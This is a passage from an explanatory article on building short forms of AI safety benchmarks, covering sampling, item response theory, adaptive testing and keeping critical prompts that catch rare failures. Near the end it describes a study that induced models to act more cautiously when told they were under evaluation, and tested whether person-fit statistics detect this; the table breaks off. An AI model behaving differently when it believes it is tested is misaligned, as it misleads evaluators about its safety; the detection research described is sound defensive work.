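Random sampling doesn't require results from earlier models. Every prompt is equally likely to be chosen, so any later model's failure rate on the short form is an unbiased estimate of its failure rate on the full battery.

Stratified sampling divides the battery into categories and draws at random within each. Taking five prompts from each of the eight categories in the 400-prompt example guarantees that none is left out. It also removes the error that comes from drawing too many prompts from a category where the model does badly. Suppose a model fails 30% of prompts in two categories and 2% in the other six, or 9% overall. The standard error is about 4.5 percentage points with 40 prompts drawn from the whole battery and about 4.1 with five from each category, so stratifying improves precision slightly without adding prompts.

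Experts can choose by reading the prompts, as the two MLCommons reviewers did in the last step of selecting their seeds. A reader can notice that two prompts make the same request, or that one is too vague to judge. Predicting which prompts will distinguish between models is much harder. In *How to Avoid the Sins of Questionnaires Abridgement?*, Kleka and Soroko (2018) warn psychologists against shortening questionnaires by intuition or leaving the choice entirely to calculation.

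Evaluators can partly automate judgments about content. *Scales++* (2025) describes a method that selects questions by the cognitive demands they make. It doesn't use models' past results, so it suits a new battery that few models have taken. With 0.25% of the questions on a public leaderboard of capability benchmarks, it predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. But exam questions are hard for different reasons than harmful requests are hard to refuse, so the result may not carry over to safety.

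### Choosing from past results

Psychologists chose items by their item–total correlation long before IRT software was common. For a safety battery, the evaluator takes the models that have already run it, calculates the correlation between passing each prompt and the score on all the others, and keeps the prompts with the highest correlations. A high correlation usually goes with high discrimination, but the correlation also depends on how many of the earlier models passed the prompt. If 97% of them did, it will be low even if the prompt sharply separates the worst models from the rest.

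Choosing prompts by correlation also tends to produce a set of similar prompts. If a battery contains many requests about fraud and few about weapons, the fraud prompts will agree best with the total score, and the short form may end up mostly about fraud. Kleka and Soroko point out the same danger in questionnaires, where an item that correlates weakly with the total may be the only one that covers some part of the trait. They used data from 519 people to shorten a 30-item questionnaire about how people tell their life stories, and compared selection by IRT, by reliability and by factor loadings (which measure how closely each item follows a common underlying trait). The IRT version was only slightly better.

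A newer method also favors questions that agree with the full score, but it penalizes overlap between them. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, start with the question most informative about the full score. They then repeatedly divide each remaining question's relevance to the full score by its overlap with the questions already chosen, and add the question with the highest result. Finally, they fit a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to the chosen questions.

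A method that selects informative questions and uses regression to estimate scores was tested on 13 capability benchmarks, keeping between 5% and 15% of the questions. With results from 30 or 50 earlier models to learn from, it estimated scores and ranked models more accurately than the other methods. With fewer models, it had trouble identifying the informative questions, and a method that aims for a representative spread of questions gave smaller errors. Adding the same kind of regression to older methods improved them too, so much of the improvement came from the regression rather than the choice of questions. An evaluator who already has a shortened test may therefore be able to get better score estimates by adding regression, without changing the prompts.

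*Highest total information.* Spagliardi and colleagues add up the information each prompt contributes across the calibration models and keep the prompts with the highest totals. The weakness of this method is that it can keep adding prompts for models that the form already measures well. Suppose the calibration set has two models, a weak one at −1 and a strong one at 2. Ten prompts have a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 2, and ten others have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.6. Each easy prompt has a total information of 1.01 and each hard prompt 0.66, so a ten-prompt form contains only easy ones. Its standard error is 0.32 for the weak model and 3.2 for the strong one, which makes it useless for measuring the strong model.

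*Greedy reduction of standard errors.* The same researchers also build a set one prompt at a time, each time adding the prompt that most reduces the sum of the standard errors across the calibration models. In the example, this method picks five easy prompts and five hard ones. The standard errors are then 0.44 and 0.55, so the strong model becomes measurable with only a small loss of precision for the weak one.

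*Spreading prompts over difficulty.* An evaluator can also ensure a range of difficulty by sorting prompts into four groups from easiest to hardest and choosing from each group in turn. This helps when the calibration pool has few very safe or very unsafe models, because the greedy method would then tend to leave out prompts suited to such models. But the evaluator may have to accept weak prompts from a group that has no good ones.

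Anchor Points clusters prompts that earlier models handled alike, with one cluster for each place in the short form, and keeps the central prompt from each. It then weights each kept prompt in the score by the size of its cluster, so a prompt from a cluster of 30 counts 30 times as much as one that was alone in its cluster. tinyBenchmarks instead clusters questions by their estimated IRT properties. Its most accurate version averages the weighted score on the chosen questions with the IRT model's prediction of how the tested model would have done on the rest.

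Clustering is meant to select prompts that represent the whole battery, while the information methods select prompts that separate models. This makes clustering appealing for estimating a full score, but it also gives a place in the short form to a large group of prompts that every model handles alike, which doesn't help rank the models.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test applies the information formula to the model under test, not to a pool of earlier models. The test starts with an ability estimate of 0 and presents the prompt with the most information at that estimate. After the judge scores each response, the software updates the estimate and picks the next prompt. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced the version that Spagliardi and colleagues adapted for safety.

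Suppose we start by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption, called a prior, counts as one unit of information and keeps the estimate finite after a single safe response. If the first prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the model responds safely, the estimate rises to about 0.52, with a standard error of 0.75. The next prompt therefore has a difficulty of about 0.52. If its discrimination is also 2 and the model fails it, the estimate falls to 0.17 and the standard error to 0.59.

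An adaptive test soon gives a very safe model only hard prompts and a weak model easy ones, so few responses go to prompts whose results are predictable. But the evaluator can't send all the prompts at once, because each choice depends on the judge's last verdict. A fixed set of prompts can run in a single batch, which matters when a person does the judging.

### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues compared these methods on six safety benchmarks. They took results for four from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran the other two themselves on 29 models for about $100. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models at random, used the rest to estimate item properties and choose prompts, and checked how well the short form ranked the ten. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and averaged the rank correlation with the full benchmark.

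The table gives the results for the shortest length tested at which the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so those figures are for the longest form tested, which had more than 3,000 questions. WMDP (Bio) is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic Red Team is a collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful responses.

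| Benchmark | Calibration models | Full length | Short form | Adaptive | Greedy | Anchor Points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 72 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 67 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 67 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 67 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 19 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
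| SafetyBench | 19 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Selection helped most on AIR-Bench, where six adaptive prompts did far better than six random ones. But the headline reduction of 99.9% overstates the benefit of selection. With 38 prompts, a reduction of 99.3%, random sampling reached 0.93 and the adaptive test 0.94. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating prompts. The IRT methods use these up quickly, and a larger random set contains some of them anyway.

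The exact savings also depend on details of the analysis. In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Spagliardi and colleagues report best savings on AIR-Bench of 99.7% for the adaptive test and 99.0% for a static form, leaving about 17 and 57 prompts. Their preprint reports 99.9% and 99.8%, leaving about six and eleven.

With only ten models to rank, a short form could swap first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, and still have a correlation of 0.94.

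On HarmBench, 17 random prompts ranked models slightly better than 17 adaptive ones. Random sets of 17 could reach 0.92 only if the models' scores were far apart, in which case nearly any set of prompts would rank them well. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that HarmBench is easy to compress because models vary little on it, which is hard to accept because small differences make models harder to rank.

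Selecting questions by information failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Random sampling needed about 556 questions to reach 0.90, fewer than any other method, and at more than 3,000 questions it was well ahead of the adaptive test. Selection still helped at very short lengths. With 19 questions, the IRT methods reached about 0.71 and random sampling about 0.46. At the longest length, choosing evenly across four levels of difficulty raised the greedy method from 0.82 to 0.91, so the unrestricted version had probably concentrated on too narrow a range of difficulty. The small number of models may also have mattered, since only 19 were available to estimate two properties for each of 11,435 questions.

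The researchers hoped that the spread of discriminations within a benchmark would predict where adaptive testing helps. In principle, selecting prompts helps more when a few are far more informative than the rest. Yet SimpleSafetyTests had the smallest spread of the six benchmarks, and the adaptive test still beat random sampling there by 0.16. An evaluator therefore can't rely on this spread alone to decide whether adaptive testing is worthwhile.

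Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and a more demanding comparison. They collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks, calibrated on three quarters of the models, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 20 random splits. Their random sets had the same number of prompts from each benchmark as the chosen sets, and they converted scores on both into full scores the same way, so any remaining difference came from the choice of prompts.

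They built one static 25-item test for each of the three traits they found in the data. The refusal strictness test had 24% less error than random sets of the same size, the truthfulness test 15% less, and the contextual harm test only 3% less. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, the 25 chosen items were as accurate as roughly 44, 34 and 27 random ones. At four cents a response, the best of the three tests saves less than a dollar per run over an equally accurate random set, not counting the cost of judging.

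The rankings also improved. The correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for refusal strictness, from 0.67 to 0.83 for truthfulness and from 0.87 to 0.89 for contextual harm. The gain was largest for truthfulness, where the rankings from random sets had been least accurate.

Adaptive testing helped most in very short tests. With about ten items, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that sound dangerous) with 18–34% less error than ten random items did. With 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50 items, random sampling estimated scores at least as accurately as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

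Adaptive selection kept its advantage over random sampling for longer on the combined score for all eight. Random sampling needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods converged only beyond 100 items. The static test was better than random sampling from 10 to 50 items and worse after that.

Of the two studies, only the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage for adaptive selection on HarmBench. The results don't necessarily conflict, because that study measured error in the score while the other measured ranking, and a method can improve one without improving the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used a smaller version of HarmBench and a different pool of models, more than twice as large.

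Random sampling has also done well outside safety. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared ten ways of shortening benchmarks for AI models that process audio. The shortened versions had 10 to 200 items, and their average correlation with the full benchmark was 0.891 for random sampling and 0.892 for selection by item response theory.

For a safety battery, these results support careful selection when the short form has fewer than about 50 prompts and there are already full-set results for several dozen varied models. Otherwise, a stratified random sample is likely to be about as good and is much easier to explain.

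### Why the best-looking prompts disappoint

An evaluator who chooses the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination will choose many whose discrimination is overestimated. Psychologists call this capitalizing on chance. Suppose all 400 prompts in the example battery have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 25 highest estimates will average about 1.6. On new models, those prompts will discriminate no better than the 375 that the evaluator dropped. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, the short form will appear to contain about two and a half times as much information as it really does.

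The errors can be much larger than 0.3 when few models are available. If a prompt divides the calibration models perfectly, so that all the weaker ones fail and all the stronger ones pass, a steeper curve always fits the data better. The estimated discrimination then grows without limit unless the software caps it. A perfect division almost never happens with thousands of test-takers, but with a few dozen models and thousands of prompts, some prompts will produce one by luck, and an information-based method picks those prompts first.

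Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, estimated item properties separately in each, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. The researchers then added regularization, a penalty that pulls extreme estimates toward typical values unless the data strongly support them. With regularization, the top items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

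Regularization makes the estimates less inflated, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of prompts. Part of the improvement comes from lower first-half estimates. Even a loss of a third makes scores much less precise than the evaluator calculated. If every chosen prompt keeps 68% of its apparent discrimination, the information near its difficulty is less than half the calculated amount, and the true standard error is almost 50% larger than calculated. The loss should be smaller in actual use than in this test, because the full set of models is twice as large as each half.

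A simulation by Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, suggests how many test-takers are enough. He generated answers to 20 questions with true discriminations between 1 and 2. With 40 test-takers, the software produced a usable solution in fewer than half of the attempts, and the highest estimated discrimination in each solution averaged 5.77. With 200, it nearly always succeeded, and that average fell to 2.64. Estimates of the test-takers' abilities suffered much less, with a typical error of 0.45 in the smaller group and 0.40 in the larger one. Errors in the estimates for individual questions partly cancel over a whole test, so they matter less when the estimates are used only for scoring. Using the question estimates to choose questions is riskier, because selection favors errors in one direction.

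Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated that second situation with banks of 197 and 788 questions. When they estimated the questions' properties from 500 people and gave 20-question adaptive tests from the larger bank, more than 90% of the questions presented at some ability levels had overestimated discrimination. The calculated information was about 30% too high over a broad range of abilities and nearly 40% too high at worst. With 1,000 people, it was 12–24% too high. Tests with randomly chosen questions hardly had this problem.

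The adaptive tests were still more accurate than random ones, and their actual errors in the middle of the ability range barely depended on whether 500 or 1,000 people had supplied the data. But their stated precision was too high. The two safety studies measured rank agreement on held-out models, so their results already include any harm from overestimated prompts. But a standard error calculated from the information formula does not include that harm, so an adaptive test that stops once its standard error is small enough will stop too soon.

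The problem grows as the short form takes a smaller share of the battery, because with more prompts available for each place, luck plays a larger part in which ones are chosen. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* makes the same point about adaptive tests. In the worst conditions Olea and colleagues report, the test used one question in 39, with 500 people for calibration. The six-prompt test on AIR-Bench used about one prompt in 950, with 72 models.

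A pool of models is also less varied than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that its 1,000 models from a public leaderboard included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper considers this harmless for item estimates based on a thousand models, but it may matter with 70, since closely related models tend to fail the same prompts and add little independent evidence. Alibaba alone developed 36 of the 192 models in the pool that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used.

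One remedy is to ignore discrimination and choose prompts by how close their difficulty is to the model's ability. Olea and colleagues found that this nearly eliminates the overstatement but makes the ability estimates considerably less accurate. In their simulation, a compromise that starts with nearly random questions and gives information more weight as the test goes on reduced the overstatement without making the estimates less accurate. They also describe an earlier proposal to estimate each question's properties twice, using one set of estimates to choose questions and the other to calculate scores and precision.

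Penalizing prompts for uncertain discrimination estimates may change little about which ones are kept. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of a health questionnaire, found that the questions with the highest discrimination also had the least certain estimates, with a correlation of 0.82. Yet penalizing the top questions for that uncertainty would hardly have changed their order.

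Before choosing prompts by how well they discriminate between models, an evaluator can repeat the split-half check on the models at hand, using existing responses. If the prompts that discriminate best in one half don't stand out in the other, past results don't justify choosing prompts this way, and random sampling is safer.

### Separating the safest models

Spagliardi and colleagues report that IRT also helps by separating models whose raw safety scores are all close to 1. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts, but their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units in estimated ability. On HarmBench, 19 models with scores above 0.95 also had widely spread abilities. If these differences are real, a battery that looks too easy for current models could still rank them.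 However, the discussion of this result gives no standard errors for the estimates.

Much of the separation comes from the change of scale. On 1,000 prompts, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to 43 failures and one, a clear difference even without IRT. The scores look close because they differ by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ability scale stretches out differences near the ends. Converting the raw scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures, has much the same effect and requires no estimates of item properties. It puts the two models at 3.1 and 6.9.

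The stretching also magnifies noise. A model with three failures has log-odds of 5.8, which differs by more than one unit from the log-odds of the model with one failure, even though the two models are only two failures apart.

When a model passes nearly every prompt, P is close to 1, and the information formula gives each prompt a value of about a² times the chance of failure. If every discrimination is set to 1, the total information from the battery is roughly the expected number of failures. The estimate is therefore imprecise when the model fails few prompts, however long the battery is.

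| Expected failures in 1,000 prompts | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a model that fails one prompt in 1,000, a 95% confidence interval for its ability is about four units wide, which is most of the distance between the highest and lowest of the 67 models. Prompts with higher discrimination would not help separate models at the ceiling. If every prompt had a discrimination of 2, the standard errors would halve, but so would the differences in ability that correspond to a given difference in failures.

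The prior makes the top estimates look more precise than the test results alone would. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, in which about one model in a billion would have an ability above 6. This pulls high estimates toward 0. By their formulas, if all discriminations were 1, a model that failed one prompt and had an estimated ability of 6 would be expected to fail seven at that ability. Its standard error would be 0.35 instead of 1.0. The error shrinks because the prior moves the estimate to a level where failures are more common and each prompt carries more information, not because there is more evidence.

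IRT can give different ability estimates to two models that failed the same number of prompts, depending on which prompts they failed. In the two-parameter IRT model, if all models take the full battery, their order depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the prompts each one passed. Difficulty has no effect, so failing a prompt that nearly every other model refused counts no more than failing a hard one with the same discrimination. Any reordering of models with equal raw scores therefore rests on the discrimination estimates, which were the least stable in the split-half test. Overall there was little reordering, and the rank correlation between ability and raw score was at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks.

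To show that IRT separates the safest models, an evaluator would have to get the same ranking from a repeat. They could estimate abilities from a random half of the prompts and check whether the top models come out in the same order on the other half. The order will often change, because each of these models fails only one to ten prompts in total. A model with a single failure will have a perfect score on one of the halves. To tell such models apart, an evaluator needs prompts that they fail more often.

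## Keeping the prompts that catch rare failures

A prompt that nearly every earlier model refused does little to rank models, so a method that selects the most informative prompts drops it. But if a new model complies with that prompt, the failure may be the most important result of the test. A short form built only for ranking therefore tends to lose the prompts that would expose a rare, serious failure, even though its rank correlation with the full battery can stay high.

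### How easy prompts disappear

Researchers remove some prompts before selection starts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deleted unanswered items and items that all their models handled alike, which cut their suite from 5,255 items to 5,067. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose responses had a variance of 0.01 or less across models. For an item that models either pass or fail, the variance is the pass rate times the failure rate. Their largest pool had 82 models, and one failure among 82 gives a variance of 0.012, so their rule removed only items with no variation. In a pool of 100 models, the same rule would also remove a prompt that exactly one model had failed.

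Selection then removes most of the remaining easy prompts. Suppose a prompt has a discrimination of 1 and 66 of 67 calibration models pass it. For a typical model, it contributes about 0.015 units of information, while a prompt with the same discrimination that the model passes half the time contributes 0.25. It would take 17 of the easy prompts to contribute as much as one of the harder ones, so a 25-prompt form will rarely include any easy prompts.

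The information formula averages over the two possible results. If a model has a 99% chance of passing a prompt with a discrimination of 1, a pass counts for 0.0001 and a failure for 0.98. Each failure is informative, but the average is only 0.0099 because failures happen 1% of the time.

A prompt that every model so far has refused can still be useful to an evaluator who wants to know about the next model, because a mistake in training or a later round of fine-tuning could remove that refusal. In a post about their study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that "an item that every model passes (or fails) is useless," which is true for comparing the models that have already taken the test.

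### Ranking people and checking a standard

Researchers in education had a similar dispute half a century ago. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an ASCD article for educators by James Popham, who took part in the dispute, traces it to the psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one with earlier trainees, which made it easy to pick the best applicants for a limited number of places. In the late 1950s he turned to programmed instruction, a method of teaching in small steps. Its developers revised their lessons until nearly every student learned the material. Almost everyone then scored near the top, so comparing students' scores no longer made sense.

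Glaser proposed in 1963 that teachers compare a student's score with a defined skill or body of knowledge. Under this criterion-referenced reading, a score might mean that a student can spell 90% of a list of 250 difficult words. A norm-referenced reading compares the student with others, so the same 90% could put someone at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the others spell.

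Popham and Husek (1969) applied this idea to the choice of questions. Test designers routinely dropped questions that everyone answered correctly because they didn't spread out the scores. Popham and Husek objected that a question covering an important part of the material should stay, whether or not it separates students. Suppose every student gets a question wrong before a course and right afterwards. The question doesn't separate students on the final exam, but it is excellent evidence that the course worked.

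The usual measure of reliability fails for the same reason. If all the test-takers have mastered the material, there are no real differences between them to find. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (Livingston, 1980) describes ten years of attempts to answer the questions Popham and Husek had raised, including how to measure reliability and how many items such a test needs. Researchers still disagreed on several answers, partly because they hadn't agreed on what a criterion-referenced test was. Some stressed a required level of performance and others a precise description of the material. Safety evaluators need both, because a required level, such as a 2% limit on failures, means little until someone has defined the set of requests it applies to.

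Hambleton and Novick argued in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) that ranking people and checking mastery require different tests. Either test can be used for the other purpose, but not well. Designers of a ranking test choose items that spread people's scores out, so many of the skills a teacher wants to check get few items or none. A mastery test ranks people badly because it tends to give everyone similar scores.

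Popham argues in the ASCD article that only the interpretation of a score is norm- or criterion-referenced, never the test itself, because educators can later interpret the same results either way. This is a useful warning about short safety tests, because a company could present a perfect score on a ranking test as evidence that its model is safe. But the choice of items limits which interpretations are sound. If the designer has removed every request that earlier models refused, the score can't show whether a new model refuses them.

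Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, made a good opposing argument that items must vary even in a criterion-referenced test. An item may show no variance in one sample, but it must have some in the population the test is designed for. A prompt that no model could ever fail measures nothing, so keeping it wastes a place in the battery.

For safety batteries, Woodson's distinction between sample and population supports keeping many of the prompts that the studies removed. If 67 models all pass a prompt, up to 4.4% of similar models could still fail it, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the 67 are a random sample, but they are whichever models the researchers could get results for. The population that matters to an evaluator also includes unfinished checkpoints and models whose users have trained away their refusals. An easy prompt belongs in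 the battery if one of these models could plausibly fail it.

A test meant only to rank models still does not need such prompts. If every model in the comparison passes a prompt, removing it lowers each model's count of passes by one and leaves the order unchanged. A developer choosing the best of 50 similar checkpoints can drop these prompts, as long as a separate test checks the chosen checkpoint for dangerous failures before release.

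### A questionnaire without its question on self-harm

Psychologists have made nearly the same cut in a widely used depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9. It asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is the standard cutoff for possible major depression. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, leaves out the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm.

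Researchers had practical reasons to drop the question about self-harm. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*, a study of American patients, used the PHQ-8, which omits it, because some interviewers had no training in mental health. The study notes that the omission has little effect on scores, since few people in the general population actively think about harming themselves. The European health survey behind *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries* also used the PHQ-8.

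The short version is excellent by the usual standards. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* combined individual results from 54 studies, with 16,742 participants, of whom 2,097 had major depression. Total scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.996. At the cutoff of 10, the PHQ-8's sensitivity was 0.03 lower than the PHQ-9's, so it missed about three more of every 100 people with major depression. Across all possible cutoffs, its sensitivity was at most 0.05 lower, and its specificity, the share of people without depression whom the test correctly clears, was within 0.01 of the PHQ-9's.

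None of these figures measures what happens to the ninth answer. Suppose two patients both score 6 on the first eight questions, but one has thoughts of self-harm nearly every day and the other has none. The PHQ-8 gives both patients a 6. The PHQ-9 gives the first patient a 9 and the second a 6. Both scores are below the cutoff, so a clinician who looks only at the total would miss the difference even on the full questionnaire. The clinician has to read the ninth answer separately. A question like this is called a critical item, which people read on its own because a single answer matters whatever the total.

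A critical item can also raise false alarms. According to *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, clinicians sometimes use the ninth question to assess the risk of suicide, but most people who answer yes to it are not suicidal. Someone qualified therefore needs to follow up on a yes with more questions. Leaving the question out does little harm in a survey that estimates how common depression is, but in a clinic it could mean that nobody follows up with a patient at risk.

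An evaluator can choose a safety battery's critical items by asking whether a single confirmed failure would change a decision. Clear requests for serious help with a biological weapon would qualify, but most requests for rude jokes would not. The evaluator has to judge this from the content of the request and the harm that could follow, rather than from past results. The evaluator should settle the list before testing the model and report the result for each critical item separately from the ranking score.

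Errors by the judge matter more when one result can delay a release. Suppose a form has 20 critical items and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. A perfectly safe model has a 33% chance of getting at least one false flag. Judges also miss real failures, as the MLCommons judge did. A person should therefore read all 20 responses, including those the judge passed, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each.

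At the earlier estimate of four cents per response, running all 188 items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed would cost about $7.50. Human attention is the tighter constraint, so an evaluator has good reason to keep the critical list short and run a larger set of easy prompts through an automated judge.

### How often a short form misses failures

Suppose a model fails five of the 50 weapons prompts in the 400-prompt example battery and passes the other 395. Its overall score is 98.75%, only 1.25 points below perfect, although it fails one in ten weapons requests. If the evaluator draws 40 prompts at random, the chance of missing all five failures is

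(360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) × (357/397) × (356/396) ≈ 0.59

Each fraction is the chance that another of the five failures is among the 360 prompts left out. The model therefore gets a perfect score on the short form 59% of the time.

| Prompts drawn at random | Model fails 1 of 400 | Model fails 5 of 400 | Model fails 20 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94% | 72% | 27% |
| 40 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
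| 100 | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 50% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The table gives the chance that the short form contains none of the failures. A form of 40 prompts will usually catch at least one failure if the model fails 5% of the battery, but it can't be relied on to catch a small cluster. Drawing five prompts from each category hardly helps. If the model fails five of the 50 weapons prompts, a form that includes five of the 50 has a 58% chance of missing all five failures.

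To reduce the chance of a complete miss to 5%, the evaluator would need 180 prompts drawn from the whole battery. If the concern is weapons, 22 random prompts from that category are enough. Running all 50 weapons prompts removes the risk for this set of prompts, but takes ten more prompts than the general 40-prompt form. Both weapons options require the evaluator to know in advance which category to worry about. The evaluator can also draw a fresh random set for each run, so that later runs may catch what the first one missed.

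A perfect score puts an upper bound on the plausible failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent random prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

The exact bound is about 11% after 25 passes without a failure, and about 0.75% after 400. The approximation is poor for a category with only five prompts on the form, where the exact bound is 45%. A model could pass all five weapons prompts and still comply with nearly half of such requests. Even a model with a failure rate of 0.75% would comply with about 75 of every 10,000 harmful requests, which can add up to many failures once the model is in wide use.

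MLCommons gives its top grade to systems with a violation rate of 0.1% or less. To establish that rate at 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,000 random prompts without a failure. Even if the 264 plain seeds in the jailbreak benchmark were a random sample, which they are not, a model that passed all of them could still have a true rate of up to 1.1% at the same confidence level.

How confident an evaluator needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Hambleton and Novick consider a student who has an 85% chance of having mastered a skill, when wrongly passing a student is eight times as bad as wrongly holding one back. Passing this student has an expected loss of 8 × 0.15, or 1.2, and holding the student back has an expected loss of 1 × 0.85, or 0.85. The examiner should therefore hold the student back, even though the student has probably mastered the skill, and should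 pass a student only if the chance of mastery is above about 89%.

The same reasoning applies to the release rule that allows a model to fail at most 2% of prompts. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After 25 random prompts without a failure, the chance that the true rate is below 2% is 41%. Reaching 89% takes 108 prompts without a failure. If wrongly releasing a model is 100 times as bad as wrongly delaying one, the required confidence is 99%, which takes 228 prompts without a failure. Developers have usually tested a model before this stage, so a more favorable starting assumption may be reasonable and would reduce the number of prompts needed.

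All these bounds depend on random selection. Suppose the battery contains 100 prompts that every earlier model passed, and a new model fails 20 of them and passes everything else. Its failure rate on the full battery is 5%. A random form of 25 prompts would miss all 20 failures 27% of the time. A form of 25 prompts picked for information would contain none of those 100 prompts, so it would always miss the failures. The exact calculation for 25 passes would still give an upper bound of about 11%, but that bound would have no statistical basis because the 20 failed prompts had no chance of being selected.

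Prompts picked for information are usually harder. If the IRT model describes the new language model correctly, a model that passes them should pass the easy ones too, and a perfect score on hard prompts is stronger evidence of safety than a perfect score on random ones. But this inference assumes that the new model finds the same prompts easy as earlier models did. A model with an unusual gap in its refusals violates that assumption, and a form without easy prompts can't detect the gap.

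### Why an adaptive test avoids easy prompts

An adaptive test can skip easy prompts even when it can select from the full battery, because each safe response raises the ability estimate and leads the test to select harder prompts.

A weapons prompt with a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1.5 would offer 0.024 units of information at the starting estimate of 0, compared with 0.56 for a prompt with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0. If the model does well and its estimate rises to 2, the weapons prompt would offer only 0.0012. The test would use nearly all its other prompts before this one. A few failures on hard prompts might lower the estimate from 2 to 1.5, which is still far from −3.

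The ability estimate would barely change even if the model were given the prompt and failed it. Suppose the model has already answered 20 prompts with a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties close to its estimated ability of 2. According to the IRT model, the chance of failing the weapons prompt is about one in 1,800, but an actual failure would lower the estimate by only about 0.12, less than half the estimate's standard error of about 0.29. An evaluator who looked only at the estimate would think the model was slightly less safe, but wouldn't know that it had complied with a request for a weapon.

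Adding a fixed block of critical items to every adaptive test solves both problems. All models get the block, whatever their estimates, and the evaluator reads those responses separately. With a budget of 40 prompts, for example, the evaluator could use 25 adaptively chosen prompts for ranking and 15 for critical items. The ranking would lose some precision, though in the studies of selection, adaptive testing gained most from its first few prompts.

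### Person-fit statistics

A failure with a predicted chance of one in 1,800 is unusual enough to deserve attention. Psychologists can find such results with person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a test-taker's whole pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. A student who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have copied some answers or stopped paying attention, even if the total score looks ordinary.

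Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a person-fit statistic called l_z. The calculation starts with the predicted probability of each response that the model actually gave, takes the logarithms and adds them up to get l. It then compares l with the value expected at that ability:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

A strongly negative l_z means that the responses were less probable than expected. Suppose the model that failed five weapons prompts has a predicted 99.9% chance of passing each of 350 easy prompts and a 90% chance of passing each of 50 harder ones. It should fail about five prompts in total, so its score of 98.75% is ordinary. The score is the same whichever prompts it fails, but the person-fit statistic l_z is about 0.4 if all five failures are among the harder prompts and about −3.4 if they are all among the easy ones.

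The researchers tested whether l_z could detect models that change their behavior during an evaluation. They added a system prompt to 196 HarmBench prompts, telling the model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every prompt in the uniform condition, only to the model's weakest harm category in the targeted condition, and only to prompts containing a particular phrase in the triggered condition. They framed the instruction in three ways: plainly, as a persona, and with an incentive.

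The cutoff for l_z was −0.87, the tenth percentile among 171 models behaving normally, so it would falsely flag 10% of normal models. Textbooks often assume that l_z follows a standard normal distribution, which would put the tenth percentile at −1.28. Using that figure would have made the test less sensitive, so an evaluator should set the cutoff from real models that took the same test.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged | Share |
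|---|---|---|
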